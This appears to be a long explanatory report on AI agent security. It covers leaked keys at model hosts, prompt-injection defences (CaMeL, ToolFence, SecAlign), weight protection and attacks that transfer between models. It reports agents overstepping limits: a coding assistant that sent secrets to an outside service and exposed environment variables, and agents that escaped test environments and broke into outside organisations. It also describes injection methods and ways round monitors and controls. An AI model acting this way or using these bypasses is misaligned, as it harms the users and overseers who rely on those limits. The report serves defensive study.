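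Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that intruders had broken into at least three companies that host AI models, the earliest in mid-July, and that none of the companies knew until Dragos contacted them. In the most serious case, thieves stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

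The thieves' next steps show how they would have used a real key. UA.News reports that they looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and added users so that they could get back in later. Adding users exposes another weakness of short-lived keys, because a thief whose key has permission to create users can keep access after the key expires.

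Moore also noticed that some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. He concluded that the intruders were copying data as requests entered the provider's systems. If so, neither a safer model nor a better-designed agent would have helped.

Two hundred keys out of two million prompts is one in 10,000, but that rate doesn't measure the chance that a prompt will leak, because many of the prompts may have gone to providers with no intruders, and a thief can steal a key without ever trying it. The experiment can prove that a provider leaked, because nobody else had the secret, but it can't rule out a leak at a provider whose canaries were never used.

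The team also found problems that involved no break-in. Resellers on a marketplace for AI services could use its standard logging to read and keep customers' prompts. Moore also recorded visits to the secret web addresses from a Chinese AI laboratory's systems after more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. Many customers choose a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider should not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Visits followed about two-thirds of the requests that carried this setting or one forbidding data collection. A visit shows that a person or program read the address, but not what else happened to the prompt. Cybernews also reports visits that came months after a single request, which are better evidence that somebody had stored it.

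Dragos sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but part of the industry acted on them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (the entry points for particular models), some as a precaution. OpenRouter stressed that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. As of 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

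The leaks could have happened without agents. A programmer who pastes a configuration file into a chat page to ask why it doesn't work sends the passwords in that file to the same kind of server. Companies that use AI only as a hosted service therefore have the same reason to keep live keys out of prompts and to replace any that get in. Agents create more chances for a leak because the harness may send a file to the provider without anyone deciding to share it.

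### Agents that leak keys without an attacker

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an example from the monitoring product of NordLayer, a company that sells network security. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some proposed changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file with the one access token it needed, but also production passwords and credentials for other internal systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it found a copy of the project without the file, it collected all the computer's environment variables, a common place to store settings and secrets, and exposed more passwords.

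In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in the company's internal documentation, but the MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether a new API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The restriction covered only one route to the documents, and the employee had enough authority to open another.

Both accounts come from a vendor whose product found the problems, and neither shows how common they are. The first is plausible because it requires only a convenient file with too many secrets in it, not malice or an unusual technical failure. NordLayer did not report that an outsider stole anything in either case. But the assistant sent live passwords to an outside service ten times, and Dragos found intruders collecting passwords from services of that kind.

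An incident at Together AI, a company that hosts models, shows how such a leak can affect a company's customers. The company said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for one of its GitHub repositories, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*. An outsider used the credential to download samples of prompts that customers had sent to three models and that the company had stored in June and July. Customers who had never used an agent could therefore have lost data because their provider used one. ENTER.CO counts Together AI among the providers that OpenRouter removed, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* found no confirmed link between the company's disclosure and the removals.

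## Which defences for agents hold up?

A company can try to keep a model from obeying a hostile email, or it can assume the model will sometimes obey and limit the damage. The Frontier Model Forum groups defences by whether they are in the model, the harness, the tools or the surrounding system. Defences in the surrounding system include filters and restrictions on the computer the agent runs on.

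A second distinction, between probabilistic and deterministic controls, is a better guide to how far to trust a defence. A probabilistic control, such as training or a filter, works only some of the time. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a blocked network route, and no wording in an email can override it. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these soft and hard defences. A hard defence can still be a bad one, because software strictly enforces even a badly chosen rule.

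### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Developers can train a model to prefer its user's instructions to injected ones. SecAlign does this with pairs of responses to a text that contains an injection. One response follows the legitimate instruction and the other follows the injected one, and training rewards the first. Some developers also give the model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions it should follow when the developer's conflict with those of a user or a web page. The hierarchy helps most when an injection openly contradicts a higher-ranking instruction. It doesn't help against a false account number on an invoice, because the number doesn't contradict any instruction.

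Classifiers are separate models that check for signs of attack in the main model's input, output, or activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). They catch text that resembles the attacks in their training data. A related technique, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the main model can more easily identify its source.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, tested many of these defences alongside a system of their own. Their results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, include:

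| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo injections that succeeded | Poisoned tool descriptions that succeeded | Long, gradual attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 15.5% | 42.3% | 82.1% |
| Spotlighting | 66.3% | 14.1% | 40.2% | 79.4% |
| PromptArmor, which uses a model to clean suspicious text | 56.5% | 1.1% | 26.3% | 65.1% |
| SecAlign training | 48.1% | 1.5% | 30.3% | 45.6% |

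PromptArmor and SecAlign stopped nearly all the familiar injections. They did much worse against the long attacks, in which the attacker spreads text over several records so that the harmful step looks like a normal part of the job. SecAlign also lowered the agent's task completion rate by almost 12 percentage points. Even the low attack success rates may be underestimates, since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat a model trained similarly to SecAlign 96% of the time.

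A filter can also miss barely disguised attacks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a very small test of Meta's PromptGuard scanner on simulated banking tasks. The agent sent money to the attacker in four of six attacked runs without the scanner and in four of six with it. In the other two runs the agent never opened the record containing the injection, so every attack that reached the agent worked. Six runs can't establish a failure rate, but they show why testers should check that the agent read an attack before crediting the defence with stopping it.

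In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks has failed, because attackers will look for the other 1%. He compares it with the older problem of database injection, where a defence that failed one time in a hundred would soon let attackers into everything. He is right that a company can't safely promise security on the basis of such a filter. Filters still have value, though, since most attackers are not persistent and cutting successful injections from 15.5% to 1.1% would spare many users. But having a filter does not justify giving an agent a password with broader access.

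Filters at least add fairly little running time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents defended by simple changes to the prompt took about as long as undefended agents. Those using Task Shield, which has a second model supervise the agent's actions, took 3.1 times as long. Instructions such as "do not delete the database" are easy to add, but Unit 42 warns companies not to rely on them, because many developers have lost data after writing exactly that.

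### Limits outside the model

A sandbox limits what malicious code can reach, but it doesn't check the content of the actions it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, a prompt injection can still leak private data in a plausible message.

Egress rules limit where an agent may send data. They have to cover more than email, because an agent can leak data just by opening a link. An attacker can tell the agent to add an invoice number to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and open it, and the server will record the full address. The Frontier Model Forum describes a countermeasure that stops agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already in a public index. An address containing the invoice number won't be in the index, so the agent won't open it automatically. A simpler rule lets the agent reach only a short list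 of sites, but it fails if one of those sites lets strangers receive messages or read public posts.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. In Unit 42's example, an agent that reads email to prepare for meetings gets a tool that can read mail but not write it. Unit 42 also suggests restricting a workplace assistant to the company's own web domains, which keeps out most text written by strangers. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials and so has less to leak.

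Permissions can also change during a task. Under what the Forum calls adaptive least privilege, the agent gets access to the calendar when it needs to add a meeting and loses it immediately afterwards. This limits how long a hijacked agent can use the permission. It works poorly for recurring jobs, because if an agent updates the calendar from the inbox every morning, a person or an automated system has to grant it access again each day.

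A rule that is easy to write can still block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that let a banking agent pay only known payees. With both models tested, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The drop was this large because the test contained few different tasks, but a company that pays new suppliers every week would face the same problem. It would need a safe way to add them to the list of known payees, and an attacker would then try to get onto that list.

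Tools need their own limits. Some developers direct users to directories of vetted tools and test any other tool in a sandbox before giving it access to real data. Shi and colleagues defend against poisoned tool descriptions by having the model plan separately with tools that may have influenced each other, which takes about 1.5 times the usual number of tokens.

None of the 41 published defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed protects availability. An attacker who traps an agent in an endless loop can run up a bill without stealing anything. A step or spending limit in the harness would at least cap the loss.

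### CaMeL: write the plan before reading the mail

The limits above treat all of an agent's emails alike. A finer rule would let the agent send a report to the accountant but not to an address that a stranger supplied. To enforce that rule, the system has to track where each piece of data came from.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps track of this. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" proposal of 2023, which uses one model to plan and call tools and another, without tools, to read untrusted text. Suppose the bookkeeper writes, "Send the March report to our accountant. Her address is in last week's meeting notes." CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

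1. The planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the notes, find the address, fetch the report, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It tags the notes with their origin and with who may read them.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the second model, which has no tools, and asks for an email address. The answer inherits the tags on the notes.
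4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If the policy allows reports to go only to trusted addresses, and this one came from a file that outsiders can edit, the interpreter refuses or asks the bookkeeper.

An injection in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program without reading the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the injection can change only the value the second model returns, which here is the address. Willison's original design would have sent the report to the false address, but CaMeL's tags and policies prevent this.

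The split also helps privacy. Finding an address is easier than planning, so the second model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company hosting the planning model then never receives the notes, so intruders in its systems, like those Dragos found at three hosting companies, could not copy them there.

### What CaMeL misses

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined which part of the design stops attacks. They sorted the 144 combinations of 16 user tasks and nine attacks in AgentDojo's banking setting. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use, so planning before reading should be enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps the attacker needed. If the task is to make a payment, for example, the attacker only has to change the recipient.

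Some attacks remain possible even with every check in place. Suppose the user says, "Read this file and pay as it instructs," and an attacker has replaced the file. The user has authorised the payment and named the source, so the tags show nothing wrong. The CaMeL team says the system isn't meant to stop this case, and Garby and colleagues find that much the same attacks remain possible in four independently built systems. CaMeL also can't guarantee that a summary is truthful, since the model that writes it has read the attacker's text.

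Garby and colleagues also found holes in CaMeL's tracking, which show that a deterministic control can fail if the code enforcing it is flawed. For example, a program might start with a flag raised and lower it if the bank balance is small. CaMeL tags the flag as secret only if the program runs the line that lowers it. If the balance is large, that line never runs and the flag stays untagged, but anyone who sees it still raised knows that the balance is large. Programmers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s, and people building new systems keep rediscovering it.

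### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. When Garby and colleagues later ran it on the banking tasks with its policy checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%) on both models they tried. Switching the checks off roughly doubled the completion rate. Claims about CaMeL's usefulness therefore mean little unless the reader knows whether the checks were on.

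In this test, the policies added fairly little security to offset that drawback. On one of the models, only three of 141 runs of the harder attacks succeeded with the checks off. Two easier attacks also succeeded, because the planning model had written a program that followed any instructions it found in a file. Policies should matter more against attackers who concentrate on changing payment details, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much more.

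Many tasks fail under a strict policy because they require data from an untrusted source to reach a sensitive tool, which the policy forbids even when nobody is attacking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies in another system. A strict one, broadly similar to CaMeL's, let GPT-4o complete 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks, and one with separate rules for individual actions and details let it complete 62.5%. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, the model completed 83.7%. Better rules recovered much of the loss, but somebody has to write and update them.

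A smaller drawback is the setup work. The planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any, so each tool needs an exact description of what it returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls writing these descriptions a modest job that a company does once.

Garby and colleagues' own agent uses the same general approach but lets the plan explicitly accept a piece of untrusted data, for example when the user has said to follow a file. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both involving the replaced-file payment. A computer has checked the proofs behind the agent's tracking, so leaks like the one through the flag should not occur. However, the proofs do not cover the planner's decisions, and a planner that accepts untrusted data too readily can bypass the protection.

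### ToolFence: let the agent read, then check what it does

ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built, lets the agent read as it works. Before the agent starts, a separate model sees only the user's request and a vetted list of tools, and turns the request into specific permissions. "Pay BillPay $100" becomes permission for one $100 payment to BillPay. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the permissions. If the agent reads a hostile message and tries to pay Mallory instead, the software blocks the call because the recipient doesn't match. It also blocks a second payment to BillPay, because the permission was for one.

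Sometimes the request doesn't contain the detail. If the user says the recipient's name is in a certain bill, the software checks that the name in the tool call appeared in that bill. If the agent needs a step that nobody foresaw, such as searching a drive for an attachment, another isolated model reviews the request and may add a permission.

Li and colleagues compared the two systems on Qwen3-max:

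| | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| AgentDojo injections that succeeded | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned tool descriptions that succeeded | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Long, gradual attacks that succeeded | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| Average time per task, in a sample of 200 | 6.3 s | 81.7 s | 10.3 s |

In a test on Llama-3.3-70B, ToolFence's fixed rules supplied most of its security. Attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with the full system and 24.0% of the time without the rules that check details such as recipients. Removing the model that acts as reviewer hardly changed the number of successful attacks, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

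That judgement is also the weak point, because the reviewer is a model and an attacker can try to persuade it. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful step look necessary by spreading instructions over several records, and the reviewer may then allow too much. The long attacks still succeeded 20% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. In a separate test of the permission checks, all five unauthorised actions that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request named the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

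The comparison needs caution because the team tested its own system against its rivals, and the zeros on AgentDojo are for six known styles of attack. An attacker who studied the reviewer might get past it. Still, the approach reduces task completion by only two percentage points, compared with 23 for CaMeL, so it deserves an independent test with adaptive attackers.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) makes a broader case for combining the two kinds of control. It is often uncertain whether a file is confidential or a command is dangerous, and a yes-or-no rule cannot account for that uncertainty. The paper's system calculates an upper bound on the probability that an action breaks the policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. In tests on agents that work in a computer terminal, the yes-or-no version blocked many harmless actions even at fairly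 low levels of security. However, the bound is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it, which an attacker can try to influence.

### The lethal trifecta, tried on an email agent

Most companies will not build their own interpreter, but they can apply a rule from Willison (2025), *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by looking at an agent's list of tools. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Removing any one of the three blocks this route to theft. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies consider forbidding agents from having all three in higher-risk uses, an idea Meta published in October 2025 as the "Agents Rule of Two".

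An ordinary email agent has all three. It can search the bookkeeper's mail, anybody can write to it, and it can send replies. The company could remove any of them:

| What it removes | How | What the agent can no longer do | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent reads mail only from approved senders | List a new supplier's invoice | Writing from an approved sender's hijacked account |
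| Private data | The agent works in a public enquiries mailbox and sees only published documents | Handle invoices | Making it send false answers in the company's name |
| Outward communication | The agent reads and drafts, the bookkeeper sends, and the harness blocks links and remote images | Answer suppliers by itself | Falsifying the list, or deleting mail if the agent has permission |

If the bookkeeper only wants a list of invoices, she loses almost nothing with the third option, because the agent never needed to send mail. If she wants it to answer suppliers while she is on holiday, every option prevents it from doing part of the job. The Forum mentions a compromise in which the agent can write only to approved recipients. It could then answer existing suppliers but not new ones, and a stranger could not use an injection to have the invoices sent to their own address.

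A single tool can provide the whole combination. Willison describes a flaw involving GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone could file, open private code, and post proposed changes that outsiders could see. Restricting the agent to a list of approved sites would not have prevented the theft, because it took place entirely within GitHub.

The rule is also harder to follow when data passes between sessions or agents. An agent might save a note from a stranger's email on Monday, when it can't send messages, and load the note on Tuesday, when it can. Or one agent might read the email and pass a summary to another agent that can send messages. The company has to treat the note and the summary as untrusted too, so it has to track where data came from, as CaMeL does.

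Willison's rule is about stolen data, so an agent that follows it may still need limits on payments and deletions.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who acknowledge a trade-off in their designs, which deliberately keep agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction matters little for a tool that sorts invoices, but much more for a general assistant, which people buy because they don't know in advance what they will ask it to do.

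### Asking the user first

When a rule is too strict, the usual remedy is to ask a person for approval. The harness pauses before a payment or a deletion and shows the user what the agent is about to do. This can catch the agent's mistakes as well as attacks, and it lets a company allow unusual actions case by case.

People tire of approving requests. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent asks for approval 40 times a day. Over 250 working days she will see 10,000 requests, and perhaps one will be an attack. By then she will have spent months clicking yes. Li and colleagues cite work from Anthropic showing that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless, but seeing so many harmless requests gives users little reason to stay alert. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing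 email when he was jet-lagged. The Forum worries that prompts people click through create only an illusion of oversight.

The user may also lack the information to decide. The bookkeeper can't answer "Pay £4,200 to account 30718842?" from memory. A better prompt would add that the account number came from yesterday's email and differs from the one on file. The harness has to take those facts from its own records, since a hijacked model could make up a reassuring explanation.

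Asking users for permission less often should help, if the agent still asks about the right actions. The Forum expects routine steps to eventually run automatically, with people seeing only the consequential or doubtful ones. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans in 2026. This mode is meant to let its coding agent skip permission prompts more safely. Fewer prompts reduce fatigue, but they make the user depend more on whatever decides which actions are safe.

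### What would survive a change of model

Training is the defence most closely tied to a particular model. SecAlign works by changing the model's weights, so a developer who releases a new model has to repeat the training and testing, and a customer who switches to another company's model loses the benefit. Classifiers that read a model's activations have the same problem. Classifiers that read text can be used with any model, but they become less effective as attackers change their wording.

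CaMeL and ToolFence depend less on the underlying model. Both work on models that the defences' builders did not train, and when Li and colleagues tested them on four models, no AgentDojo injection succeeded against either. But both need a model that can turn a request into a correct plan or set of permissions, so the share of tasks they complete will change with the model. Better models should make fewer planning errors, but they might also find ways to write programs that weaken the separation between instructions and data, as the planner did when it wrote code to obey whatever a file contained. The interpreter's tags and the permission checks would remain useful as long as agents act by calling tools with identifiable inputs.

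Sandboxes, egress rules and narrow credentials are the defences that depend least on how models work. A mail server that rejects send requests made with a read-only token will do so whether the request comes from today's language model, a different kind of AI, or a thief. These controls still need maintenance, because the software enforcing them can have flaws. A more capable agent may find a flaw in a sandbox that an earlier one would have missed.

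Human confirmation would also still work if the model changed, but it might not if use increased greatly. A person who could review ten actions a day can't review ten thousand, however trustworthy the model is.

A control may still work after the model changes but no longer be worth keeping. In the aiAuthZ test, one of the two models resisted every attack without the payee list, so the list's only effect was to block an honest payment. The test covered twenty combinations of task and attack, which is far too few to justify removing the list. But if models became reliably hard to hijack, companies could relax some limits on what agents read and where they write. They would have less reason to relax the checks on payment details, because a model that never follows a stranger's instructions can still mistake a false invoice for a real one.

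## How does a failure on one side weaken the other?

AI developers run agents inside their own networks to write training code, start experiments and repair servers. If an attacker hijacks one of these agents, or it misbehaves on its own, it becomes an insider threat that may reach the weights. Conversely, someone who steals the weights can use them to look for ways to hijack every agent that runs on the same model.

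### Agents as insiders

An agent has no special access to its own weights, so it can copy them only if one of its tools can open the file or break into a machine that holds it. This is hard for an agent on a customer's laptop but may be much easier for one inside the developer's network, because it may already have credentials for the computers that train and run models.

Suppose a laboratory's coding agent is repairing a failed experiment and opens the documentation of an outside software library. An attacker has added a paragraph telling coding agents to include a "compatibility" file. The agent copies the file into the laboratory's code, and a second model reviews and approves the change. The file later runs on a machine that can read the weights, so the attacker has code running there without having had to log in to anything.

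RAND left most kinds of prompt injection out of its 2024 list of ways to steal weights. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues listed the theft of protected models as a possible result of malicious text in a model's input. They also mentioned text designed to fool models that review code, which would defeat the only check in this example.

Agents can also cause trouble without any attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on one task for a long time. Staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the test environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging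 Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations.

These cases are good evidence that a developer's agents can reach external systems without being told to. They are weaker evidence of a risk to the weights, since an agent that escapes from a test machine would still have to get past whatever protects the weights.

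### How far do defences against spies also stop models?

The AI insiders that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind include misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) as well as compromised ones. Either kind might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. They say the defences against such models "substantially overlap" with defences against states, though version 0.1 of their standard has none specific to misaligned AI. They don't go through the overlap item by item, but their controls allow a comparison:

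| Control | Against a state | Against the developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on data leaving the enclave that holds the weights | Slows a theft even if nobody detects it | Works the same way |
| Only tested and signed code runs beside the weights | Keeps out malware | Keeps out code an agent has written until it passes the same tests |
| Shielded racks | Block stray signals that a spy could record | Block signals that an advanced model might produce on purpose |
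| Two people approve sensitive actions | A spy has to recruit or fool both | An agent has to fool both |
| Background checks and interviews | May expose a spy before the company gives him access | No equivalent |

The claim holds up fairly well for theft but is much weaker for sabotage. An agent whose job is to write training code can spoil that code without moving any data or exceeding its permissions, so a cap on outgoing data won't help. Thiergart and colleagues recognise part of this difference, because their building rules depend on whether a laboratory is guarding only against theft or also against sabotage and models acting on their own.

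Many agents are also copies of the same model, unlike human insiders. A foreign intelligence service has to recruit each spy separately, but a paragraph that hijacks one agent may hijack every copy. If a laboratory used a second copy as the second approver, it would lose most of the benefit of requiring two approvers.

On the other hand, a developer can monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, while an employer has nothing comparable for a suspected spy. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of this reasoning in all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The written reasoning may not fully explain why a model acts as it does.

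OpenAI's other new security measures resemble defenses against a foreign state. The company is isolating the machines that run code written by models, tightening access to weights, and arranging its networks so that a single break-in doesn't open a route to the internet or to other internal systems. OpenAI was responding to misbehaving agents, but it also guarded its weights more closely as a result, which is some practical evidence that protecting weights and protecting deployed agents overlap.

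### What stolen weights give an attacker

Nasr and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if he knows the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. Such an attacker can start with a string of arbitrary tokens, calculate which replacements would make the model more likely to write a request to forward the invoices, try some of them, and repeat. If he has a private copy of the model, nobody else sees his failed attempts. An attacker who has only the provider's API has to guess and watch what happens, and the provider may close his account.

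In a post about protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI says it wants to use its white-box access to its models, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power to find injections before outsiders do. Someone who stole the weights would also have white-box access, but not necessarily the other two advantages. Computing power may matter a great deal. OpenAI has trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, and its training took as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. The company says that using GPT-Red in training helped cut failures on its hardest direct-injection test to a sixth within four months. Few criminals could pay for such a search, but a state that had stolen the weights probably could.

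The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety points out that a developer can fix flaws in a closed model as people discover them, but has very little control over an open one, which malicious users can alter. Some safeguards are also outside the weights. In a cybersecurity test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to try to break into surrounding infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. A thief's copy would run without either. The copy does not change other people's agents, but the thief can use it to write attacks on them.

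Having the weights does not guarantee that an attack will work. *SecPO* (2026) tried two white-box attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, after training it to resist prompt injection. Between 5.8% and 10.6% of attempts succeeded, depending on the attack and the training method. These low rates may partly reflect weak attacks, since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat a similarly trained model.

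The weights also don't show a thief what else the agent is reading, such as what the bookkeeper asked for this morning or which other emails surround the hostile one. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows every word in the model's input, but notes that this is often unrealistic. *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests a defence against attackers who know the weights and the defence's exact settings, notes that open weights alone give no access to the agent's tools. A read-only mail token, for example, still stops the agent from sending mail. Weight theft therefore does the most damage to agents that rely on the model's training for safety.

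Attackers can also attack agents without the weights. Only nine of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed assume access to the weights, and research has been moving towards agent attacks that don't require it.

### Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

A thief who has the weights of the model an agent runs on can develop attacks on that model directly, so the attacks don't need to work on any other model. An attacker without those weights might practise on a free open-weight model, or steal one company's weights and go after another company's agents. Both plans depend on transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also works on another.

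*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. In a contest, 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models and produced 8,648 successful injections. The organisers then reran 2,679 of these against all 13 models and two others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

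*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest.

If this pattern holds, practising on a weak free model is poor preparation for attacking the best agents, and the most resistant model's weights are the most useful to steal. Their theft would also endanger agents built by other companies. But no contestant used model weights. Contestants typed their attacks into a web page, could adapt an idea from one model to the next, and saw the agent's whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers rarely can. With only 44 attacks in the Opus group, sampling error alone could move each rate by 12 to 15 percentage points.

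The reruns also apply to the simpler case of a thief who has the right weights. When the organisers repeated an attack on the model it had originally beaten, it didn't always work, though attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time. An injection that a thief perfects on the stolen copy may therefore fail against the deployed agent even if the model is unchanged, and a different harness or a new filter would lower its chances further.

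Research on chat models suggests that a weak model can sometimes be a good place to practise attacks on other models. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on the small Llama-3.1-8B transferred better to closed models than those developed on the other open models tested. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), jailbreaks built on open models worked on GPT-4 Turbo 69% of the time with one set of requests and 20% with another. However, getting forbidden text out of an older chatbot is a different task from hijacking an agent.

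There is little direct evidence that stolen weights make deployed agents easier to attack. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) built injections from the internals of two small open models, but tested them only on those models, two close relatives, and GPT-4o-mini. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) split an attack between a trigger in the user's request and a hidden template in one of several cooperating agents. When both parts came together, the attack worked 73% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 69% with an open model. However, it required a tampered agent and did not require GPT-5-mini's weights.

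None of these experiments built an injection from a commercial model's weights and tested it on a product that runs on that model. OpenAI comes closest, since its automated testing found a new class of injections and prompted a security update to Atlas. But OpenAI describes full use of its white-box access as a long-term aim, so the update doesn't show how much the weights help in finding injections.

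### Keeping the weights in and the tools out

The surest way to keep weights from leaving is to cut their network off from the outside world, but an agent that can't reach a mail server can't answer mail. Thiergart and colleagues resolve part of this conflict by separating the model from its tools. The weights stay in an enclave, and experiments that the model designs run elsewhere on the sealed network, on confined machines with limited privileges. A research agent would work roughly like this:

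1. The researcher's request enters the enclave through a controlled interface.
2. A server in the enclave runs the request through the weights and produces, for example, the code for an experiment.
3. The code leaves over a connection whose hardware limits the amount of data that can pass.
4. A confined machine outside the enclave runs the code.
5. The results go back in, and the loop continues.

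The agent can freely test its code on the outer machine, but it cannot install anything next to the weights because the enclave blocks interactive programming and runs only signed code.

This arrangement depends on the weights being much larger than the output the laboratory needs. Thiergart and colleagues state that assumption and say a laboratory needs other controls if it fails. They have not settled how tight the cap should be. In the earlier example, a cap of 5 gigabytes a day would stretch the theft of a 1-terabyte model over 200 days. At about 4.5 bytes per token, that cap allows 1.1 billion tokens a day, enough for roughly 250 agents that each write 50 tokens a second continuously. If an intruder could first compress the weights 16-fold, the laboratory would have to tighten the cap 16-fold to keep the theft at 200 days, leaving enough output for only about 16 agents.

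The laboratory can run more agents by sending out less data for each one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output, removing it would allow 2,500 agents instead of 250. Any program that monitors the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave, under the same strict rules as other software there.

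They also suggest that the protected model send out only a high-level plan, which a less capable model outside would carry out. Much less data would then leave the protected model, and the outer model's weights would be less worth stealing. But the outer model may be easier to hijack. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Across all 13 models, the correlation between ability and resistance was not statistically significant, so a laboratory would have to test its own outer model.

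Traffic into the network is harder to control than traffic out, because a few sentences can be enough for an injection. The draft standard screens everything a model might take in, including prompts, code, configuration files and images, though the screening is imperfect. A research agent therefore can't browse the live web and can use only material that has passed screening.

An agent that answers suppliers' emails can't work on the sealed network. Its provider can still keep the weights on different machines from the agent's tools, so that hijacking the mail tool doesn't give an attacker direct access to the weights. The cap on outgoing data doesn't protect the mailbox, because a password or a request to forward ten invoices takes up only a few hundred bytes, and any connection that lets an agent do useful work can carry that much.

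## How is security effort divided today, and who argues for what?

Companies seldom publish how they divide their security budgets between protecting model weights and protecting deployed agents. They do publish security promises, and in 2026 Anthropic also described staff it had moved and a training run it had postponed.

### Promises about weights

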